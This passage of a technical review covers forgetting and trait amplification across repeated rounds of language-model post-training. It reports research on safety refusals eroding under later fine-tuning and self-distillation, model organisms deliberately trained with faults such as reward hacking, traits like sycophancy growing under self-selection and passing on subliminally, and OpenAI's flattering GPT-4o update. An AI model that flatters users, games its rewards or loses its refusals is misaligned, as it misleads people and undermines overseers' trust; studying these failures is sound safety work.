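For each problem, $n$ is the number of selected solutions, $n'$ is the number of those that are correct and distinct, and $n^*$ is the number the developer wants. Once a problem has $n^*$ correct, distinct solutions, more of them bring no benefit. The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the last, as lack of variety became a bigger problem than inaccuracy. Changing both settings worked better than changing either alone.

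| Remedy | What it changes | What it preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Limit on rare tokens in correct answers | Token entropy, but not variety of methods in DAPO runs |
| KL-Cov or balanced updates | Updates that lower entropy most | Token entropy |
| Reward model for steps | Choice among correct solutions | Variety of equations and coverage |
| B-STaR | Sampling temperature and selection | Coverage |
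| ExpDis | Source and selection of solutions | Variety of methods and coverage, but not wording |

In ExpDis, solutions from the separate explorer helped only when a filter removed the bad ones and reinforcement learning then taught the student to use the rest reliably. On one competition benchmark, the complete method scored 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary DAPO. Removing either the filter or the reinforcement learning lowered the score to 49.8%.

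## Forgetting earlier abilities and earlier safety training

A round of alignment training can damage abilities it doesn't train, including the habit of refusing dangerous requests. A later round may therefore undo what an earlier one taught, which researchers call forgetting.

### Measuring a loss against the best earlier round

To detect forgetting, one has to compare a model with the best earlier result, which may not be the original model's. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, define two suitable quantities for the checkpoints of a single run, and they work equally well for rounds. Let $m(q,k)$ be the chance that the model from round $k$ answers question $q$ correctly, with round 0 as the original model, and let $m^*(q,k)$ be the best chance reached so far. Then

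$$G_k = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,k) - m(q,0)], \qquad F_k = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,k) - m(q,k)]$$

$G_k$ is the *attained gain* and $F_k$ the *unrecovered loss*. The net improvement is $G_k - F_k$.

Suppose that over two rounds a model's accuracy in mathematics rises from 40% to 60% to 90%, while its success at rhyming rises from 50% to 70% and then falls back to 50%. The average of the two rises from 45% to 70%, and a comparison of the first and last models shows no loss in either skill. But rhyming fell 20 points from its peak and mathematics didn't fall, so the unrecovered loss, averaged over the two skills, is 10 points.

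Noise inflates this measure, so small tests can show forgetting where there is none. If a model's true accuracy stays at 50% and developers test each of five versions on 100 fresh questions, the best score will be about six points higher than the last on average.

Two other kinds of loss are easy to confuse with forgetting. Preference training often lowers some of the original model's abilities, an effect known as the *alignment tax*. Testing the model after every round can show whether this loss happened only once. If the score drops five points in the first round and no further in later rounds, repetition did not cause the drop. An ability can also be suppressed without being erased, which can be identified only by trying to recover it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a little retraining, or just a well-chosen prompt, brought a lost ability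 back.

### Why new data can erase an old behaviour

All of a model's skills share the same weights. If the data for round 3 contain no poems, the training loss doesn't rise when the model's poems get worse. The model then keeps the progress it made on poems in round 2 only if the round 3 updates happen not to undo it.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, reduce the problem to one old behaviour and one new one. The model produces the old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and already knows how to do both perfectly. If supervised training uses only examples of the new behaviour, and the two never overlap, the loss is

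$$-\log(1-\beta) + \text{constant}$$

Let $\beta$ be the old behaviour's share of outputs. If no training examples show the old behaviour, the part of the loss that depends on $\beta$ is $-\log(1-\beta)$. This falls whenever $\beta$ falls, so training drives $\beta$ towards zero. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples show the old behaviour, that part of the loss becomes $-\lambda\log\beta-(1-\lambda)\log(1-\beta)$, which is lowest at $\beta=\lambda$. Replaying 5% old data would then keep the old behaviour at 5% of outputs.

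The model describes behaviours that are alternative responses to the same prompt, such as refusing and complying. Writing poems and solving equations are responses to different prompts, so training on one weakens the other only through the weights they share. For such skills, the calculation explains why nothing preserves the old behaviour, but it can't predict how much will be lost.

### Llama 2's rhymes

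Meta documented forgetting across successive rounds of alignment training for Llama 2. Through the third version, Meta used rejection sampling to select answers only from the immediately preceding version. The models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but gives no figures. It had found the rhyming problem by reading outputs rather than by a formal test.

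Each version restarted from the base model, so the third version's weights had never been through the second version's training. The rhyming skill must therefore have been lost through the data or the reward scores. Restarting protects the base model's abilities, but anything learned since has to be taught again, and if the previous version's selected samples contain few good rhymes, the next model has little to learn from. That would explain why old samples helped, although Meta didn't test whether the same number of extra new samples would have worked as well.

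### Three ways to hold a behaviour in place

Bringing back old samples is a form of *replay*. In supervised training, replay changes which behaviour the loss favours, as in the calculation above. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that in reinforcement learning, if the training target already includes the old behaviour, replay can keep that behaviour from being left out of small batches without needing to change the target. A behaviour that makes up 1% of a policy's outputs is absent from 53% of batches of 64 samples. Replay can add examples of it to the batch, with weights that correct for their extra frequency.

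The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards what the reference model would do. As Shen, Milani and colleagues point out, a reference fixed at the original model protects only what that model could already do. In round 3, it doesn't protect a skill learned in round 2, and may even pull the policy away from it. Moving the reference to the latest model protects the new skill but also lets drift accumulate, as calculated earlier. Developers usually compute the penalty on the current round's prompts, so it restrains behaviour on other prompts only indirectly.

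On-policy sampling, in which the model trains on its own latest responses, tends to change the model less. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by a short method 60% of the time and by a long method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. Training on its own correct answers moves it towards using the short method 86% of the time and the long one 14%, a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from where it started. A supervised dataset that always uses the long method would move it 2.3 nats. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that keeping only a model's correct samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. Under some further conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also ends at the closest always-correct policy.

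### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Some training settings can reduce forgetting only because the model learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention at each level of performance on the new task. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities nearly unchanged, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of them as they improved on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics.

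Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with other tasks. Their supervised data consisted of correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. "Loss elsewhere" is the average fall, in percentage points, on tasks the model did not train on, including two safety tests:

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
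| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The two groups agree that training on the model's own current samples is what limits forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. An offline method that did use wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little change in forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

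Two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in their language models. When they trained the classifier on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in their language models. After training on its own original answers to knowledge questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a divergence of 3.0. After training on another model's answers to instructions, it lost only 6.2 points at a divergence of 47.8. KL divergence is therefore a useful indicator of forgetting within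 one task, but a poor way to compare forgetting across different tasks.

In one experiment, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised training on correct answers from the original model caused severe forgetting, even though the model had written them itself. When they sampled new answers from the current model at the start of every epoch, the model matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. This is a form of expert iteration in which each round continues from the current model. Repeating the round protected old abilities in this case because the new samples kept the training data close to what the model was already doing.

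### Several tasks in a row

Those comparisons used one new task at a time. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and text on seven tasks in sequence, without replay. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. Across all seven tasks, final accuracy averaged 54.0%, compared with 62.9% for supervised training on all the tasks together, and was on average 10.4 points below each task's best.

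Reinforcement learning largely preserved performance on earlier tasks, and its final results were comparable to training on all the tasks at once. On a general test of college-level questions, it raised the score from 52.1% to 54.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 40.1%. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because Shenfeld and colleagues still found an advantage for reinforcement learning after varying the settings widely.

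Lai and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in which examples update the model. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards an answer it would almost never give. This is compatible with the on-policy explanation, because a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never samples.

### Losses that averages hide

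Reinforcement learning can still cause severe forgetting. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained image-processing Qwen models on one unfamiliar domain at a time. Accuracy on an object-counting test fell by as much as 67% of its original value, while science and reasoning scores improved in the same runs. An average can hide such a loss. If one benchmark falls by 63% and nine others each rise by 7%, the average change is zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average change for the one, two, three or more benchmarks that fell furthest. Lai and colleagues tested general ability on only three benchmarks, which could easily miss a loss this specific.

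Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies used tasks that pre-training had largely covered. Chen, Razin and colleagues' simulations support this, because reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. The effect may be weaker for text, since Kumar and colleagues report that forgetting was already small in four text-only models.

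Their remedy is to record the original model's predictions on sequences of random tokens before training, then penalise the model for changing those predictions during training. Across three domains and three model sizes, the worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every other method they tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark. When there were enough of them, the random sequences matched or outperformed a selected set of real examples. This is useful because developers rarely know in advance which ability a round will damage.

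A model can also forget how to solve problems that it is still training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues tracked individual problems during single GRPO runs with a fixed set of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on many mathematics problems, but its unrecovered loss was 17.5 points by the end. A model's own updates change which solutions it samples, so problems it has mastered stop producing a training signal, and it can forget how to solve them.

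To test whether this sequence matters, they collected the successful solutions from GRPO runs and used supervised training to train one new copy of the starting model on them in their original order and another on them in shuffled order. This is close to the second type of control described earlier, which trains once on everything a chain produced. In all six settings, the original order led to more forgetting. For a small Llama model trained on coding, the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and an accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% for the shuffled order. Since the data were identical, the order caused the difference. The original order also produced higher peaks in every setting, so the model learned more as well as forgetting more.

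A developer can replay a model's old solutions during training, but can't shuffle in ones it hasn't written yet. Shen, Milani and colleagues added a small supervised loss term on past correct solutions, favouring problems the model had recently found hard. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%, although the attained gain fell from 28.2 points to 22.1. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. The exception was a puzzle task on which the model had stopped learning early under ordinary training, so it had little to forget. Replay raised accuracy on that task from 31.8% to 58.6%, because it brought back solutions the model no longer sampled.

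### Safety lost in later fine-tuning

Later training on ordinary tasks can weaken a model's refusals because it seldom includes dangerous requests. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after a single stage of training on mathematics or coding. Across four models, supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and reinforcement learning by 1.53. About half the changes from supervised fine-tuning were improvements, so a large change didn't always make a model less safe.

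Elcock and colleagues also tested checkpoints within that stage. Some losses partly recovered, including one in sycophancy, but the model's internal representations continued to move away from the original. Other losses kept growing. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on following instructions by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested four successive stages of supervised fine-tuning: general instructions, grade-school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. None of the data was designed to be harmful. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 520 harmful requests, averaged over the stages:

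| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a KL penalty | With selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 43.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 17.8% | 6.0% |

Before this training, the rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama. Safety therefore fell substantially, but an average over stages can't show whether it fell in a single stage or a little at each one.

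The selection method uses the size of each example's gradient to measure how strongly it would change the model, and trains on examples with gradients near the middle of the range. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which conflicted with the aligned models' tendency to write long ones. Selecting examples at random left Qwen2.5's unsafe rate at 31.1%, so training on fewer examples doesn't explain the improvement. Bach and colleagues suggest that examples with large gradients pull the model back towards its behaviour before alignment. If so, safety training had suppressed unsafe behaviour without erasing it, and that behaviour returns when the model forgets the refusals.

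The KL penalty hardly helped here, whereas Elcock and colleagues found that a strong one reduced the average shift from supervised fine-tuning from 4.68 points to 2.29. Their measure also counts improvements as shifts, so a penalty that prevents all change scores well on it. The two penalties may also differ in strength. Neither result is enough reason to rely on a KL penalty alone to preserve refusals.

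Bach and colleagues also report accuracy on grade-school mathematics after each later stage of ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | After mathematics | After medical questions | After reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6% | 44.1% | 40.4% |

Qwen2.5 and Llama regained most or all of their mathematical skill without further training in it, so the medical stage had mainly suppressed it. Qwen3 continued to decline. If the models had been tested only after the medical stage, all three would have appeared to have the same problem. Testing only after the last stage would have missed the temporary loss in Qwen2.5 and Llama.

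### Evidence from three or more alignment rounds

The studies by Lai et al. and Bach et al. follow long training sequences in which each stage teaches a different task. Alignment rounds, by contrast, usually return to the same broad aims with new prompts and judgements, so each round repeats much of what the last one taught. Models may therefore forget common skills less than these studies suggest, but they could still lose a skill such as rhyming if few prompts call for it.

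There is little direct evidence from three or more rounds of alignment training. Llama 2 went through five, but the evidence of forgetting is an informal observation. Liu and colleagues' length-penalised model, described earlier, got worse at grade-school mathematics over three rounds of iterative DPO. Its first and last scores don't show whether the decline happened in the first round or grew over later ones, and the model may never have been better at mathematics than it was at the start.

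*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026) also criticizes research on the alignment tax for mostly comparing models before and after a single round. It proposes training an open model over several rounds and scoring different abilities separately. It reports no experiments, so it isn't evidence that such forgetting occurs.

A convincing study would put copies of the same model through at least two series of training rounds, one using only the newest data and one also replaying a fixed share of old data, with equal amounts of training in each round. It would also train a copy in a single long round with the same total training, and test common skills, rare skills and refusals after every round. If a skill declined, the researchers could briefly retrain both the final model and the original on it. If the final model relearned the skill much faster, the repeated rounds had probably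 suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

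## Traits passed on when models train on model outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up tendencies that nobody meant to pass on. With each round of such training, these tendencies may fade, persist, or grow until they dominate the model's answers.

### Errors in iterated distillation and amplification

One early alignment proposal depended on this kind of copying going well. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post about a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a loop with two steps. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to many copies of the current assistant. In *distillation*, developers train a new assistant to produce the combined system's answers directly. If $A_n$ is the assistant in round $n$ and $H$ is the person, then

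$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

The new assistant is faster than the group it imitates, so the person can use copies of it for harder questions in the next round. Christiano hoped the assistants would become very capable while staying aligned with the user's interests, because a person takes part in every amplification step.

OpenAI tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a network. The training signal came only from small steps, such as joining two paths into a longer one. These problems have exact answers, so they test whether a model can learn from work split into parts, but not whether values carry over when a model trains on model outputs.

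Critics doubted that good behavior would carry over from weak assistants to the stronger systems built from them. A weak assistant may behave well only because it can't do much harm, and well-behaved assistants can still combine into a system that behaves badly. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano himself listed possible fatal flaws, including errors that amplification makes worse and that are hard to control.

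Suppose an assistant gets 0.1% of questions wrong. Each question in the next round needs five of its answers, one wrong answer makes the result wrong, and distillation adds another 0.1% of errors. Over four rounds the error rate rises to 0.6%, 3%, 14% and 54%. If three copies answered every question and the majority won, the rate would stay near 0.1%, provided the copies made mistakes independently. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

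An inherited flaw grows if each round of training multiplies it by a factor greater than one, and fades if the factor is less than one. Experiments can measure this factor for particular traits.

### Seven traits and three training methods

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports measurements for seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers first trained models to show one of these traits, then trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, based on answers to twelve questions per trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above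 the first trained model's score.

| Method | Training data in each round | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Last model's answers to requests for advice | Original model | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Synthetic documents | Last model's free-form documents | Original model | 12 of 270 trials amplified |
| DPO, continued | Last model's answers, preferred to the original model's | Last model | Amplification across many settings |
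| DPO, reset | The same kind of pairs | Original model | Mostly no amplification |

The rare cases where a trait grew during supervised fine-tuning were fragile. Optimism about luck grew when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples and trained on 30 or 40 generated answers in each later round. With 26 examples instead of 24, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. When they reran the 24-example chain ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten reruns. When they also retrained the first model, no trait grew in any rerun.

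Small samples probably explain much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random set of 30 typically differs from half by about nine percentage points, and the next model trains on that skewed set. With 1,000 answers, the typical error is under two points. In the experiments, bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 rounds.

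The results with synthetic documents were similar. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Some of this growth persisted when batch size and learning rate changed, so it may not all be due to chance.

When traits grew in these two settings, the models usually became less coherent. One model scored near the maximum for belief in luck by writing little except lucky emojis. With continued DPO, sentences became very short, but the judge still rated most answers as coherent, so a model could become much more biased and still seem to work.

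### The direction built into the DPO experiment

Each round of the DPO loop labels the newest model's answers as preferred over the original model's, so training amplifies whatever distinguishes the two. The researchers meant this to represent users who keep preferring the latest version, and they acknowledge that real users might stop once a trait became extreme.

We can calculate what ideal DPO would do with such labels. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_j$ for the model from round $j$. With a continued start, where the last model is also the reference,

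$$\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_0} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on the prompt. With a reset start and the original model as the reference, the factor is $1/\beta$ instead. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 12% of the first trained model's. At $\beta=1$, the continued chain raises it to 14%, 20%, 36% and 75% over four rounds, while the reset chain keeps it at 12%. The trait grows faster in the continued chain than in the earlier calculation for a moving reference because here the reward also gets stronger every round.

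But one of the published runs used $\beta = 0.1$, where the ideal factors are 11 and 10. Ideal training would then amplify the trait from either start, but in practice resets mostly prevented amplification, probably because real training stops far short of the ideal. A reset model has only one round to move away from the original, while a continued model adds to the distance covered in earlier rounds. Resets failed in only one configuration, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

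Resets are therefore a useful precaution but not a guarantee, since a longer or more aggressive round can undo their benefit. The comparison also doesn't pass the matched single-round test, because the continued chain received more total training than any one reset model and the researchers did not train a single round of the same length.

### Rare outputs and model collapse

Training each model on the previous model's outputs can change what the models produce, even when nobody prefers one output to another. An output with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. A model trained only on those samples is unlikely to produce it, so later models have even less chance to learn it. Researchers call this loss of rare outputs, and the decline in quality that follows, *model collapse*.

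*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a test on a language model with 125 million parameters. Over ten generations, each model trained on its predecessor's text, with or without some fresh text. The model's perplexity on human writing, which is lower when it predicts better, started at 47:

| Fresh text in each round | Perplexity by the tenth generation | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
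| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Chance losses explain only part of this. In the chain without fresh text, 59% of the rare words survived, whereas a model of random sampling predicted 33%.

Extra training is not the main cause either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares five generations of training on model outputs with five generations of training on real text. By the end, the 160-million-parameter model trained on model outputs had 2.13 times the perplexity on real text of its counterpart trained on real text. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.46.

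Sampling software can make collapse look faster than it is. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of varied wording to a sampling program that gave every request the same random numbers and reused them in each generation. Changing the numbers between generations, or between requests, kept wording varied through the third generation in two models. Without the repeated numbers, five models drifted slowly. Three became incoherent while their variety scores stayed high, so a high variety score does not rule out decline.

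### What original data and human choices change

Original data give each round something to return to. Suppose a rare phrase appears in a model's outputs a fraction $\rho$ as often as in its training data, and original text makes up a share $\lambda$ of every training set. The phrase's frequency then settles at

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\rho}$$

of its original level. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and there is no original text, 35% of the frequency is left after ten rounds and almost none after a hundred. With 10% original text it levels off at 53%, and with 50% at 91%.

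Developers can also keep every batch of data, original and generated. In the same example, the phrase then retains 81% of its frequency after ten rounds and 66% after a hundred. It still declines, but more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. Keeping every batch limits random errors even more effectively. If all batches are the same size, the combined variance of these errors never exceeds about 1.6 times that of one batch, whereas training on only the latest batch adds the same amount of variance every round.

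Mixing original data into each round's training set dilutes new traits. If 30% of the training data is original text that lacks a trait, the model must produce that trait 43% more often than it appears in the training data for the trait to stay equally common from round to round. Mixing in original data does not reduce flaws which that data already contains.

In alignment training, people or reward models also choose which outputs to keep. If they apply the same preference every round and each model reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on, the preferred answers come to replace the rest, as they do with a moving reference.

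Disagreement among judges can stop a model's outputs from narrowing. Suppose one group of judges is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to keep answer A as answer B, a second group prefers B just as strongly, and each group chooses half the training data. A model that starts out giving answer A 70% of the time will give it 66% of the time after one round, 63% after two, and eventually 50%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, finds that competing preferences can preserve a range of behaviours. If the groups choose one after another, as developers and then users might, the order affects the result, and one group's preferences can come to dominate.

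### Diffusion models trained on their own answers

The way a model generates text can introduce the trait. Diffusion language models start from a blank answer and fill in several tokens at once, choosing each without seeing the others from the same step. A model that has learned both "New York" and "Los Angeles" might fill in both words in one step and write "Los York". If the next model trains on that text, it learns the mistake as part of the language, even with perfect training.

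In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) studied two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, over four rounds of training on their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Each round started from the model produced by the previous one. When the models filled in tokens in random order, the marker that ends an answer appeared earlier and earlier, with text continuing after it. Its average position moved from token 199 to token 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream. Accuracy fell from 13.5% to 3.0% in LLaDA and from 5.8% to 2.3% in Dream.

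Two common remedies did not stop this. When the original LLaDA's answers, written one token at a time, made up half of every training set, the marker still moved to token 61. When Han kept only correct answers, accuracy rose to 21.7%, but the marker moved to token 48. The filter checked for the final number anywhere in the text, including after the marker. Only 1.6% of answers were correct when judged by the text before the marker.

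Developers usually have diffusion models keep their most confident tokens first. Under that rule, each model's answers grew more alike over four rounds, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.1% in LLaDA and from 41.5% to 30.3% in Dream. Filtering for correct answers prevented LLaDA's loss of accuracy, but its answers became even more alike.

Han also had the model from the first round write one token at a time, to separate the effect of filling in several tokens at once from errors in training. In LLaDA, training errors moved the marker 52 tokens earlier, and filling in tokens at once moved it another 48. In Dream, the shifts were 24 and 26 tokens. Although Han measured these shifts on different questions, they suggest that about two thirds of LLaDA's total change and just under half of Dream's came in the first round. The rest came in later rounds, but Han did not run one long round to check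 whether extra training alone would have caused it.

### When selection favours a trait

Many training loops generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a condition under which this amplifies a trait. For a given prompt, let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{the response has the trait}\mid \text{its score is } s)$$

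If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, picking the best of $k$ candidates makes the trait at least as common as before, and a larger $k$ never reduces the effect. If $\eta$ never rises, selection has the opposite effect. If $\eta$ is constant, selection doesn't change how common the trait is.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and a judge gives a high score to 75% of the sycophantic answers but only 50% of the others. If developers train each new model on the best of four answers from the previous one, and the new model matches the sycophancy rate of its training data, that rate rises to 27%, 35%, 43% and 53% over four rounds. This can happen even if the judge rewards warmth rather than sycophancy itself, as long as sycophantic answers are warm more often.

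Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested *consistency training*, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt. They used 108 "model organisms", open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to have a particular fault. After one pass with one of seven methods, they measured whether the fault had become less common:

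| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training | 72% |
| Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Selecting among the generated answers explains little of this. Trait rates usually differed by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, and in a reward-hacking test, generating a single candidate worked about as well as choosing among many. Africa and Mani conclude that the overall character of the generated answers mattered more than which ones the methods kept. They also suggest that consistency reinforces sycophancy because sycophantic answers steadily agree and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms.

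Plain training on the model's own answers barely changed sycophancy, which fell by 0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their drafts, and by 6.0 points with a method based on *self-rewarding*, in which a model judges its own work. Africa and Mani attribute such increases to selection and scoring, but the revision method did not involve choosing between candidates, and in their version of self-rewarding the model wrote just one answer and put its score in front. Asking a model to revise or grade its own work may be enough to make it more sycophantic.

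Because each run had only one pass, these results don't show whether sycophancy would keep growing with more passes. They also depend on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in those with it.

In a full self-rewarding loop, the model ranks several of its own answers, trains on the ranking, and then judges the next round, so a bias it learns in writing answers can also affect how it judges them. An independent judge can also be biased, but its bias doesn't change as the model trains. DICE, described earlier, takes its rewards from the policy and got worse in its third round, though its experiments did not isolate this cause. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* cites other work in which training models on their own outputs strengthened their preference for their own writing.

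### Traits that filters miss

A model may pass on a trait even when every visible example of it has been removed from the training data. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that appear unrelated to it, usually when both began as the same model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to favour owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any output containing words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations.

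The original model never mentioned owls in answers about favourite animals, while the first model mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and was still 21.1% in the tenth. These rates come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their first models produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may overstate how well such traits usually survive.

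A test of behaviour alone could have missed the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference. Vo and colleagues also added each tenth-generation model's average difference in activity to the original model's activity. At the strongest setting, this made the original model mention owls in 19% of answers across the three chains, even without the system prompt.

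Harmless-looking data can also weaken safety training. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models to respond as they would if they had seen a short extra message, such as praise, without showing them the message. They started with dangerous requests that the models refused. As training continued, two 14-billion-parameter models went from complying with about 30% of the requests on a separate safety test to more than 90%. The effect was stronger in larger models. A message telling the model not to help did not have this effect.

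Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the message slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that repetition builds on the change. The original model was no more likely to comply when it saw the message, so copying it perfectly once should not have weakened refusals. Repeatedly updating the teacher is therefore a likely cause, though they did not report a control with a fixed teacher. The model learned from its updated self after every prompt, so the experiment resembles one continuous run more than a series of alignment rounds. The reported figures come from the most compliant checkpoints that still wrote sensible answers. Prompts chosen to weaken refusals produced the effect, but most ordinary harmless prompts did not.

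### Two cases in deployed models

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

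Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and trial users liked the update. The case doesn't meet the criterion for a failure that needs repetition, although it is often used as a warning about feedback loops. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, but it attributes the problem to changes made in this one. A single round with a badly balanced reward could have produced the same result.

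OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit lasted through several releases and grew again with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

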